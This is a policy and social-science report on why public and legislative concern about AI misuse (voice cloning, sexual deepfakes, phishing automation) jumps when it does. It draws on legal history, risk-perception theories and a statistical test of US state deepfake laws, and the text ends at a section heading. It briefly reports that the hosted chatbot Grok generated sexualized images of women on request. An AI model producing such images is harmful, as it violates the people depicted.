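# When a form of AI misuse becomes a public concern, and how evaluations could see it coming

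## The question, the terms and the three cases

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm people. Common forms are phone fraud using cloned voices, sexual images forged from ordinary photographs, and deceptive emails that a language model tailors to each recipient. People committed the same wrongs by cruder means long before AI could help them. The public and legislators paid little attention for most of that time, then came to pay a great deal within a few years. This report examines what determines when such a change happens, and whether someone testing the technology could have predicted it.

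English law on forged sexual images provides a contrast. When Parliament made "revenge porn" an offence in 2015, skilled users had been able to put one person's face on another's body with image-editing software for about 25 years. Parliament deliberately excluded such forgeries. The explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* give the example of a non-sexual photograph merged with a sexual one, which the offence did not cover if only the alteration made it sexual. When peers tried to widen the offence in November 2016, the government's minister replied that a photoshopped image was distressing but could not do the same degree of harm as a genuine one (Lords debate, filed on Parallel Parliament under *Baroness Williams of Trafford*, 2016).

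Seven years later Parliament reversed that position with the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which made it an offence to share, without consent, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises officers that this wording covers deepfakes and that the offence took effect on 31 January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then extended the law to people who create such images but never share them, as the law firm Lawtons explains in *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?* In October 2026 the Home Office issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on new offences for nudification tools, software that makes a sexual or undressed image of a real person without consent.

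People have wanted to make such pictures for nearly as long as photography has existed. According to The Conversation, a New York photographer named Le Grange Brown was accused in 1888 of selling pictures of "undraped women" in saloons. He had taken portraits of hundreds of society women and pasted their heads onto nude bodies.

The contrast is less clear outside England. A US bill of 1888 would have required a woman's written consent before anyone used her portrait in trade or advertising, but it failed after photographers opposed it. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* describes a later American bill that died in the Senate. Two Australian jurisdictions did pass laws covering altered images. Under the NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images) Bill 2017*, an intimate image included an altered one that appeared to show a person's private parts. LSJ, a journal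 for lawyers in New South Wales, dates the bill's introduction to 24 May 2017. The Australian Capital Territory followed that August with similar wording in its *Crimes (Intimate Image Abuse) Amendment Act 2017*. Deepfake websites date only from that year, so convincing AI forgeries can hardly have been the reason for these laws. A narrower contrast is still defensible. Legislators who dealt with forged sexual images at all before AI did so in one clause of a broader law, but the forgeries and the tools that make them have since become a legislative subject of their own.

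### Terms

A *misuse category* is a kind of harmful use that people name and regulate as one thing, such as voice-clone fraud. The boundaries of a category can move. The Law Commission advises the government on law reform in England and Wales. Its report *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) described four separate offences, each with its own definition, none of which covered forged images. The Commission proposed a single category covering any image, "original, altered or created in any way".

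*Intent* is the wish to commit the misuse, with or without the means. Brown had both intent and means. A man in 1888 who had the same wish but no darkroom had only intent, and he appears in no record.

*Incidence* is how often the misuse happens, whether or not anyone notices, and it is hard to observe. The Law Commission cites at least 28,201 police reports of disclosing private sexual images between April 2015 and December 2021, but that count should include no forged images, because the offence excluded them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 30 countries and international organizations, found that the use of AI in scams, fraud and intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are still limited.

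*Salience* is how much attention a problem gets, and it needs to be measured separately for the public, the press and policymakers. Polls that ask people what worries them measure public salience, and monthly counts of newspaper articles measure press salience. Policy salience shows in bills, consultations and ministerial time. One example is the statement on sexually explicit deepfakes made in Parliament on 7 January 2025 (Hansard, 2025). A *salience jump* is a rise that is abrupt compared with earlier values in the same series.

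The form of misuse with the highest salience may not have the highest incidence. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) a week before the 2024 US presidential election, named election interference as the synthetic-media threat that had caused the most public alarm. It also put non-consensual sexual material at 96 percent of all synthetic videos online in 2019.

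Three thresholds describe what a technology makes possible. A technology crosses the *realism threshold* when people in the relevant setting can no longer reliably tell fake from real. CSIS tested nearly 1,300 people on images, audio and video and found them about as accurate as a coin toss. The definition includes the setting because a cloned voice that listeners would detect in a careful comparison through headphones may still convince a frightened parent on a poor phone line.

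The *accessibility threshold* is the point at which people without special skill, money or equipment can commit the misuse. An app that turns an uploaded photograph of someone into a fake nude in minutes has passed this threshold, but Photoshop never reached it.

The *break-even threshold* is the point at which a misuse begins to earn its perpetrator more than it costs. Suppose 1,000 scam emails cost $10 to produce and each victim loses $50. If one recipient in 1,000 pays, the batch returns $50 and makes a profit. If one in 10,000 pays, it returns $5 on average and loses money. Someone who makes an AI image for sexual or spiteful reasons may earn nothing, in which case the threshold applies to whoever sells the tool.

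A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI system can do, or can help a person do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because capability evaluations before release could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Voice cloning, image synthesis and phishing automation

Voice cloning produces speech in a particular person's voice. The software takes a recording of the person, extracts the features that make the voice recognizable, such as pitch, timbre and rhythm, and generates new speech with those features, either from typed text or by converting someone else's voice as they talk. The recording may be only a few seconds long and can come from a video on social media. Before AI, a caller who posed as a grandchild in trouble relied on a bad line, a plausible story and the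 victim's panic. A skilled mimic could sound more like the grandchild, but only after studying the grandchild's voice.

Forgers used to work by hand in Photoshop, which took time and experience, or with early neural networks, whose pictures often looked obviously artificial. Image synthesis now relies mainly on diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's description. To depict a specific person, it needs photographs of that person. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dates the decisive change to September 2022, when a technique called DreamBooth let users adapt a model to an individual with three to five pictures. Early misuse had mostly targeted celebrities,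 but after DreamBooth the photographs in a yearbook or family album were enough.

Phishing automation uses a language model to write deceptive messages in bulk. A short program takes a list of recipients with some facts about each, such as an employer, a job title or a recent purchase, and prompts the model to write one message per person. Before AI, a fraudster could either send one generic text to millions of people or research a single target and write to that person alone. The second method, called spear phishing, was profitable only when the target was valuable. CSIS put the cost of more than 1,000 individually personalized emails at under $10 in 2024. The same sum bought 30 minutes of synthetic speech in a target's voice.

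A different threshold matters most in each case. A competent human writer could always produce a convincing phishing email, so the important change is in cost. A good photo editor could already produce a convincing forged image, so the change is mostly in who can make one. Realism matters more for voice cloning than for the other two, since few people could ever imitate a particular stranger's voice.

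### Hosted services and open-weight models

Who can use a capability depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. With a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, screen the output, keep logs, suspend an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train it further on material they choose, and nobody can recall the copies.

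Two releases in 2022 show the difference. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted service. It had filtered sexual material out of the training data, and it blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights, a licence and a filter for explicit images that anyone who downloaded the model could easily disable. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful use of DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of individuals, whereas derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them. Stable Diffusion's training data also contained a substantial amount of sexual material, so some of the gap may come from the training data rather than from openness.

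Most people who make such images never download a model. Developers publish models on distribution platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai, other users retrain them on explicit material and upload the results, and operators of nudification apps build on those versions. The customer only has to upload a photograph. The app is also a hosted service, but its operator wants the misuse. One open release can therefore move the accessibility threshold even for people who don't know what model weights are.

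Hosting by the developer doesn't guarantee effective safeguards either. CSIS judged the safeguards on commercial products to be inconsistent, and in early 2026 the hosted chatbot Grok generated sexualized images of women when users asked for them.

### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that public concern about a category of misuse follows the crossing of a threshold rather than a change in intent. If the claim is right, concern should stay low while the misuse is crude, difficult or unprofitable, even if many people want to commit it, and rise after the threshold is crossed. A jump in concern with no earlier crossing would count against the claim, as would a crossing that nobody outside the field noticed for years.

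Any crossing also has to be judged against older methods. CSIS observed that AI spread fastest in financial fraud, where it gave criminals a large advantage over their existing methods. It spread less in political falsehoods, because real pictures in a misleading context still worked well and cost almost nothing. A test that measures only the quality of a fake would not show how much it improves on older methods.

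One rival explanation is the *trigger event*, a single publicized incident after which attention jumps. On 22 May 2023, a synthetic photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and briefly moved the US stock market. If incidents like this cause most jumps in attention, the date of a jump depends largely on luck, and no capability evaluation will predict it closely. The two explanations overlap, since a crude picture would probably not have moved the market.

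Another is a real rise in incidence, where people become concerned because there are more victims. According to Kamachee and colleagues, reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. A fourteenfold increase is hard to dismiss, but the figures count reports rather than crimes, and they include grooming guides and other kinds of exploitation as well as images. Publicity alone can increase reports, because people who have heard of a problem are more likely to recognize and report it.

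Of the rival explanations, campaigning has the most support in the English record. In the same 2016 debate, the minister also rejected a proposal to criminalize threats to share an intimate image. The Law Commission notes that such threats were an offence by 2022, after a successful public campaign, for which it cites the domestic abuse charity Refuge. Making such a threat requires no AI, and no technical threshold explains why the government changed its mind. If campaigners could reverse that decision without help from technology, they may also have played a large part in reversing the minister's other 2016 decision.

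These explanations can overlap. A crossing can raise incidence, more incidents give the press more chances of finding a striking one, and victims who come forward give campaigners evidence. The Kodak camera, which was small, cheap and simple, had such effects in the 1880s. According to The Conversation, it set off a boom in covert photographs of women. In 1890 a Broadway singer, Marion Manola, took two men to court over a picture taken without her consent, and two jurists used her case that year to argue for a legal right to privacy. New York enacted such a right in 1903, after another woman's case. Easier access came first, but it took lawsuits, advocates and more than a decade to produce a statute. A rival explanation defeats the claim only if its cause can produce the jump without a crossing, as the campaign on threats seems to have done.

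"Sudden" describes the public attention and not necessarily the technology. Undressing tools became steadily easier to find from 2017 onward, and image quality improved through several generations of models before 2022. Gradual improvement can still produce an abrupt response once viewers believe the pictures or beginners can make them. That point is hard to identify. Kamachee and colleagues place it in 2022, with the release of Stable Diffusion in August as the main step toward wide access. But a month earlier, the Law Commission had recommended that the law cover altered images, in a project the Ministry of Justice requested in 2019. It cited 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021 on a single website for digitally undressing women in photographs. Beginners may therefore already have been able to make this one kind of image by the time the better-known models appeared.

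## Why attention follows capability when intent stays the same

Steady technical progress can produce an abrupt social response because a small improvement in a tool can greatly increase the number of people who use it for harm, and a small increase in visible harm can greatly increase the number who talk about it. Criminology explains the first effect. The second has several competing explanations, from psychology, sociology and political science.

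### Opportunity

In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson asked why crime in the United States had risen while incomes, schooling and employment improved. Their answer, routine activity theory, holds that a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, with no guardian capable of preventing it. Cohen and Felson took people's inclination to offend as given and looked at changes in targets and guardians. Burglary could rise without people becoming more dishonest, because more of them were spending their days away from home, which left houses empty, and valuable goods such as televisions had become light enough to carry off.

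AI tools change the same two conditions, the supply of suitable targets and the presence of capable guardians. Anyone with a few seconds of speech online is now a suitable target for voice cloning. The guardian may be a bank clerk, a developer's content filter or the listener's own doubt, and a better clone overcomes that doubt. Cohen and Felson wrote about crimes in which offender and target physically meet, so applying their theory to online fraud extends it.

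Steady improvements in tools can also produce uneven growth in misuse. Suppose that 100,000 people would like to forge a sexual image of someone they know, and that the time they are prepared to spend is normally distributed, with a mean of five hours and a standard deviation of an hour and a half. If the job takes ten hours, about 43 of them will do it. At eight hours about 2,300 will, at six about 25,000 and at four about 75,000. Each improvement saves two hours and nobody's wishes change, but the first adds about 2,200 perpetrators and the third nearly 50,000. The figures are invented and ignore any new intent that easier tools might create. They illustrate that incidence grows fastest when the difficulty of a misuse falls past the level that most would-be perpetrators will tolerate.

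But more harm does not guarantee more attention. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the example of deer on American roads. Deer herds had grown 54-fold since the 1940s, and in 1996, 500,000 collisions with deer killed 100 people. The media seldom covered these deaths but reported heavily on industrial waste dumps.

### What an incident signals

People respond to what an incident implies about the future as well as to the damage it did. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared lay and expert judgements of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts, whose ratings followed annual deaths more closely, ranked it twentieth. Slovic traced much of the public's view to whether a hazard seems uncontrollable or catastrophic, which he called dread, and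 whether it is new, poorly understood or hard to observe. An accident involving such a hazard has high *signal value*, meaning that people take it as a warning of more and worse to come.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) illustrates the idea with two kinds of accident. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. But a small accident in a nuclear reactor or genetic engineering laboratory may cause great public concern, because it suggests that nobody fully understands or controls the risk.

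A caller who fools a grandmother by mimicking her grandson resembles Slovic's train wreck, since everyone knows that con artists exist. If the caller uses a cloned voice, the victim loses the same amount, but the theft has more signal value because it suggests that any stranger could copy any voice. A clone realistic enough to pass for the real person also makes the hazard harder to observe, one of the qualities that alarmed Slovic's respondents. On his account, concern should jump at the first convincing cases, before there are many victims, and later cases should attract less concern as the method becomes familiar.

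Kasperson and colleagues describe how such a signal changes as scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on information about the event, each strengthening some parts and weakening others. Groups and institutions then respond, and their responses have consequences of their own. Concern tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it, when someone dramatizes it, and when it carries powerful symbols, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy.

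The consequences can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. Radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant will probably kill nobody, but the accident brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25 percent, including cheese from rival French producers. AI misuse could follow the same pattern. A scandal about forged images in a school might increase concern about cloned voices, giving voice cloning a salience jump even though it had not crossed any threshold of its own.

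The framework also covers serious dangers that society pays little attention to. Its examples from 1988 include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether a theory of amplification would ever predict the reaction to a new risk. Signal value is easier to identify after the public has reacted.

### How concern spreads

Whether someone shows concern also depends on how many others already do. An editor may ignore a story until rival papers run it, and a legislator may stay silent until colleagues speak. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a mathematical model of such choices. In this model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. These personal thresholds are separate from the technical thresholds for realism, accessibility and break-even.

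Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

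Suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins, because everyone else now needs to see at least two people rioting first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below *x*, and let *r*(*t*) be the share rioting at time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. For everyone to join, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less at every level *L* from 0 to 99 (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). The second crowd fails this test at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

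A gradual change can close such a gap. Suppose everyone in the second crowd becomes slightly more willing to riot, so every threshold above zero falls by one. The two people who now have a threshold of 1 join the person who broke the window, and the riot spreads to all 100. If better fakes make every editor, campaigner and legislator slightly more willing to speak, attention could stay flat through many improvements and then jump after one more. Granovetter did not study press coverage or legislation, but he suggested applying the model to rumours, voting and the spread of innovations.

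He also warned against inferring people's dispositions from the outcome. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. By the same logic, we can't conclude from years of silence about forged images that people were indifferent to them, or from a sudden outcry that many people changed their minds.

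Nobody can measure every editor's threshold, so the model seems to make the date of a jump impossible to forecast. Macy and Evtushenko's simulations suggest that a rough forecast may still be possible. In them, each person has a probability of acting, which rises as the number of participants approaches and passes that person's threshold. At one of the noise levels they used, someone with a threshold of 2 has about a 45 percent chance of joining a riot of one at each step, so a single gap in the thresholds is much less likely to stop a cascade. The outcome depended less on chance differences in the group's make-up and more on how strongly its members favoured acting. A little randomness could even start a cascade in a group with no instigator. If attention behaves like this, a forecaster has a better chance of predicting a range of dates than a particular month.

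Kuran and Sunstein explain why people follow one another's alarm. Some know little about a danger and reasonably assume that other people know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they do not want to look callous or foolish. An *availability cascade* combines these two motives with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. A salient event usually starts the cascade. Talk about it makes examples easier to recall, which makes the danger seem more likely, so more people talk about it.

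Such a cascade can most easily spread a mistaken belief when people have little reliable information of their own. While forgeries are crude, anyone can look at one and decide the danger is small. Once people can no longer tell fake from real, they have to rely more on what others say. Crossing the realism threshold may therefore help alarm spread, as well as making the misuse more harmful.

Campaigners also have a large role in the theory. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades availability entrepreneurs, and argue that the weaker side in a dispute can win by timing its campaign well and pressing the right groups, even if observers at the start might have predicted the opposite. The English campaign against threats to share intimate images, which succeeded without any change in technology, fits this account. The consensus a cascade produces may last indefinitely, but it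 can also be fragile because so little information supports it.

### From concern to law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect policy. He uses the term *focusing events* for sudden, uncommon and harmful events that policymakers and the public learn about at roughly the same time. The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024, which imitated President Biden's voice, is a plausible example. Under Birkland's theory, attention should rise immediately after such an event, especially if organized groups are ready to use it.

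Capability affects the wait for a nationally reported misuse incident because it affects how many incidents occur. Suppose that one incident in 1,000 becomes national news. With ten incidents a month, the chance of a national story each month is about 1 percent, and the average wait is more than eight years. With 1,000 incidents a month, the chance is about 63 percent, and the average wait is about a month. Luck still determines which incident becomes famous and on what day, so a trigger event can explain the date of a jump in public concern, while the crossing of a capability threshold explains why the jump came in that year and not a decade earlier.

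Attention alone rarely produces a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when three things come together: a problem that people recognize, a proposal that officials consider workable, and favourable politics. He called this opportunity a *policy window*, and it usually closes quickly. Crossing a technical threshold creates only the problem. In England, the Law Commission's proposal was ready and the Online Safety Bill was already before Parliament. Without them, the same public concern might have taken much longer to produce a law.

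Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained the long quiet periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A small group of officials and interested organizations often controls a policy area and presents its problems as solved, technical or dull, which discourages outsiders from taking an interest. Opponents break this control by changing how people see the problem or by taking it to a different institution, and policy then changes a great deal in a short time. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*.

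In England, as forged sexual images became more convincing, the minister's 2016 argument became harder to defend, and several new offences followed. This roughly fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that one successful law made the next one easier to pass.

### How attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, divides public attention to a problem into five stages. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the account at length. In the first stage, the problem exists and some experts worry about it, but the public does not. In the second, a dramatic series of events or some other cause alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people learn how much a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangements. In the fourth, interest declines as some people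 become discouraged or bored and a newer problem draws attention. In the fifth, attention returns only occasionally, but its average level stays higher than in the first stage, and the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

Downs expected this cycle for problems that directly hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are not exciting enough to hold public interest. Nudification meets the first two conditions, because most people are not victims and the image models behind the apps have many popular, lawful uses. The third is doubtful, because sexual scandal attracts readers and each new generation of tools gives journalists a new story. Public attention may therefore return to AI misuse more often than to problems like poor public transport.

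Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public became interested than afterwards, which counts against the claim that attention follows a crossing. If he was right, the public discovers old problems late, and those problems need not have worsened recently. American reports of child exploitation involving generative AI show the opposite pattern, since they rose steeply in 2024, when public concern was already high.

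### Blame and attention

Intent matters a great deal in criminal law, which may seem to contradict the claim. The 2015 English offence required proof that the offender meant to cause distress. The 2023 Act's basic offence dropped that requirement, but it still applies only to someone who intentionally shares an image without reasonably believing that the person shown consents. Intending to cause alarm, distress or humiliation makes the offence more serious.

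Blame and attention depend on different facts, however. Someone who spends all night on a forgery that fools nobody may deserve as much blame as someone who succeeds in a minute with an app. A court judging either of them has to ask what that person knew and intended. A legislator deciding whether the problem deserves a bill has reason to ask how many people could do the same thing, and the app increases that number. Changes in capability can therefore determine when legislators take an interest, even if the law still punishes intent.

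The theories support only the weaker claim that a crossing makes a jump in attention more likely, because it produces more incidents, gives each one more signal value and may close the gap that was holding back a cascade. The deer collisions show that a crossing isn't enough to cause a jump, and the campaign on threats shows that a jump can happen without one. It is also hard to check that intent stayed the same, since people who intend misuse but lack the means leave few traces.

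Another problem is that most of these theories can explain almost any jump in attention after it happens, because an analyst can nearly always find a dramatic story, an energetic campaigner or a disputed expert report. A better test would compare misuse categories that crossed a threshold with similar ones that did not, and count the crossings that nobody noticed.

### Whether it is reasonable to track capability

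People who worry more about a misuse because the tools have improved are making a forecast, and often a sensible one. If many people want to commit a misuse and only its difficulty stops them, a tool that removes the difficulty is better evidence about next year than last year's victim count. A single case can also be informative if it shows how easy the misuse has become. A convincing forgery from a film studio reveals little about what other people can do, but one made by a schoolchild with a free app implies that millions of people could make another. Concern is also more useful early, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

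Kasperson and colleagues argue that public concern partly corrects technical estimates of risk, which usually count deaths, injuries and damage but omit effects such as a loss of trust in institutions. Kuran and Sunstein add that it can be rational for people with little information to rely on others' judgement, and that campaigns sometimes force a debate on long-neglected problems.

One argument for calling this pattern a bias is that it can draw attention away from large present harms. Police have received thousands of reports about genuine intimate images, and a government that focused only on forgeries would neglect those victims. According to *Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005), the availability heuristic can make some risks stand out whatever their actual size. *Fear and Liberty* (Sunstein, 2004) adds that people focus on the worst case and ignore how unlikely it is, which can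 lead to excessive regulation and unjustified limits on civil liberties. Precautions can also create risks of their own. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of a plant's operation.

Much of this disagreement is about growth. Suppose an old fraud has 10,000 victims a year and a new one has 100. If the new fraud doubles every year, it overtakes the old one within seven years, and early concern was justified. If it runs out of willing offenders after three doublings, it levels off at 800 and the old fraud remains the larger problem. To tell which will happen, evaluators need evidence of capability, an estimate of how many people want to commit the fraud but currently can't, and a comparison with existing methods.

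Tracking capability is thus a reasonable way to decide where prevention is urgent, but a poor way to divide money among existing victims. The public doesn't track capability very closely. If it did, concern would rise when a tool appeared, but most of these theories predict that it rises only after an incident. Few people read technical evaluations, so an incident may be the first evidence they see. But a vivid incident can happen long after a capability threshold is crossed, or before, and the availability heuristic raises concern in the same way in both cases.

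### Predictions about timing, trigger and decay

The table applies each theory to a misuse that AI has made easier or more convincing.

| Theory | Timing | Trigger | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine activity (Cohen and Felson) | Incidence rises as opportunity grows; no prediction about attention | Easier targets or weaker guardians | Incidence falls if guardians recover |
| Signal value (Slovic) | Early, while victims are still few | An incident involving a new or dreaded hazard | Concern falls as the hazard becomes familiar |
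| Social amplification (Kasperson and colleagues) | As information spreads; may begin with a different misuse | Heavy, disputed or dramatic coverage | No fixed pattern; stigma and new rules may last |
| Threshold model (Granovetter) | Flat, then abrupt | A small change that closes a gap between personal thresholds | None in the basic model, where nobody leaves |
| Availability cascade (Kuran and Sunstein) | Fast once people begin to follow one another | A salient event, often with campaigners ready to use it | May last indefinitely, or collapse after a small shock |
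| Focusing events (Birkland) | Immediately after the event | Sudden, uncommon and visible harm | Attention fades sooner if no organized group sustains it |
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | When problem, proposal and politics coincide | A crisis, a change of government or a scheduled decision | The window closes quickly |
| Punctuated equilibrium (Baumgartner and Jones) | Long delay, then a burst of policy change | A new view of the problem or a new institution handling it | Attention falls, but the new institutions remain |
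| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | After a period in which mainly experts worry | Often a dramatic series of events | Gradual decline to a level above the original one |

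## Dating a jump in concern and finding its trigger

The safer way to date a jump in public concern is to choose a measure of attention, find out when it changed, and only then look for incidents and product releases shortly before that date. People who start with incidents tend to choose the one they remember best, which may have happened well before or after the change began. For example, a fraud with a cloned voice in 2019 drew headlines but little official action, while a fake phone call in January 2024 brought a federal ruling within three weeks. Official warnings about cloned voices had begun ten months before that call, so it can't explain the whole change.

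### Choosing the series

| Series | What it measures | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| News counts | Press attention, by day or month | One agency story in 200 papers counts 200 times; a search for "deepfake" misses articles that use other words |
| Search volume | Public curiosity | People who want a cloning tool type the same words as people who fear one |
| Bills and rules | Policy attention | Legislatures meet on fixed calendars, copy one another and take months to act |
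| Complaints to authorities | Victims who recognize a crime and report it | Most victims never report; new forms and categories change the count |
| Opinion surveys | Concern among people who never search or complain | Pollsters ask rarely and change the wording |

An analyst should fix the series, search terms and start date before looking at the numbers, because with five series and a free choice of dates, they could easily find a jump near almost any incident.

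Complaints are the easiest series to misread. According to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), reported scam losses in the United States reached a record $15.9 billion, while some estimates of the annual total exceed $500 billion. If those estimates are right, victims report about 3 percent of what they lose. Publicity that raised the share to 6 percent would double reported losses even if the number of scams stayed the same.

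Surveys come closest to measuring public concern, but they can date a change in it only if they repeat the same question. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) used scenarios about a fictional chatbot to survey 960 Americans on 12 kinds of failure, including malicious use. Participants were widely aware of visible faults in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems in how developers collect data. The survey measured awareness at one moment, so comparing it with an earlier survey that asked different questions wouldn't establish a trend.

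Bills and laws have the advantage that anyone can count them from public records, so they are a good series for a worked test.

### Testing for a break

A change-point test checks whether two averages, one before a break and one after, describe a series much better than a single average does. A simple version tries every possible break. For each one, it averages the yearly values on each side, then adds up the squared distance between each year's value and the average for its side. The break with the smallest total is the best candidate. To check whether chance could have produced it, the analyst shuffles the years into random orders and counts how often a shuffled series contains a break at least as good.

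The advocacy group Public Citizen keeps a list of state bills on deepfakes in elections. The following series counts the laws marked as enacted in its *Tracker*.

| Year | Laws enacted | Total squared distance if a new level starts this year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 412 (no break) |
| 2020 | 0 | 399 |
| 2021 | 0 | 361 |
| 2022 | 1 | 305 |
| 2023 | 3 | 241 |
| 2024 | 23 | 179 |
| 2025 | 8 | 405 |
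| 2026, to 21 October | 6 | 411 |

The best break falls at the start of 2024, when the average rises from 1.2 laws a year to 12.3. But this result fails the shuffling check, because 30 percent of all possible orderings of these eight numbers contain a break at least as good. Squaring gives the 23 laws of 2024 so much weight that any ordering with that year first or last contains such a break.

The Pettitt test avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the differences. It compares every year before a possible break with every year after it, then counts the pairs in which the later year is higher and subtracts those in which it is lower. For a break at the start of 2023, the later year is higher in all 16 pairs. Only about 3 percent of random orderings score that well. A break at the start of 2024 scores 15 out of 15, so 2023 ranks first only because that break allows one more pair. There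 was probably a lasting rise, and it began in 2023 or 2024, but eight yearly figures are too few to tell which.

Even the 3 percent is too low, because shuffling assumes that each year's laws are independent of the last, but states copy one another. PYMNTS's *State-Level AI Legislation Balloons Amid Rise of Deepfakes* quotes a lobbyist for the software industry group BSA, who said in February 2024 that much of the deepfake language was similar across states and that he saw "a lot of coordination". Pluribus News reports that Public Citizen itself drafted a model deepfake bill and supports efforts to pass such laws in the states, so the rise partly reflects a successful campaign.

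The election calendar is another possible explanation, since 2024 was a presidential year. Counting laws by two-year election cycle removes most of the calendar's effect. States enacted 2 laws in 2019–20, 1 in 2021–22, 26 in 2023–24 and 14 so far in 2025–26. The 2019–20 cycle also included a presidential election but had far fewer laws than 2023–24.

Monthly figures would date the break more precisely, but they need reliable dates. Public Citizen says Texas enacted its law in June 2019, whereas *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) gives 1 November.

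### Checking the date against other counts

A date for the jump that appears in only one tracker may reflect how its compilers collect bills. Yanora (2024), writing for the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia, counted an average of 28 deepfake bills a year from 2019 to 2023 and 294 in the first half of 2024, which suggests the jump came in 2024. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, which covers a smaller set of bills, puts it in 2023. In states whose sessions follow the calendar year, it found 1 bill in 2022, 59 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 125 in 2025.

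The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. An average of 28 bills a year over five years means 140 bills, and Yanora's figures would look the same if most of them had come in 2023. CAID's count is also incomplete. It lists no deepfake bills in Indiana or Michigan, but Public Citizen records a Michigan law from November 2023 and an Indiana law from March 2024. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) covers 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and also reports a surge in 2024. Most of the evidence therefore favours 2024 as the year of the largest rise, with some increase in 2023.

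The date also depends on the misuse category. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* lists sexual-deepfake laws in Virginia and California in 2019 and in Hawaii and Georgia in 2021, and says the pace picked up in 2023. A single count of "deepfake laws" would mix this earlier rise with the later rise in election-deepfake laws.

Another check is to compare the series with a wider one that the misuse should not affect much. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made legislators more interested in AI of every kind, and Pluribus News dates the acceleration in deepfake laws from then. If deepfake bills had only risen along with other AI bills, their share of the total would have stayed about the same. By BSA's count, nearly half of the 407 state AI bills in early February 2024 dealt with deepfakes. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed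 into Law* (2025) counted 301 deepfake bills among 1,080 AI bills, or 28 percent. These counts come from different organizations, but they suggest that deepfakes received special attention in early 2024 and that bills on other AI topics grew faster afterward. Testing the rise itself would also require the share for 2022, before ChatGPT.

### Voice cloning from 2019 to 2026

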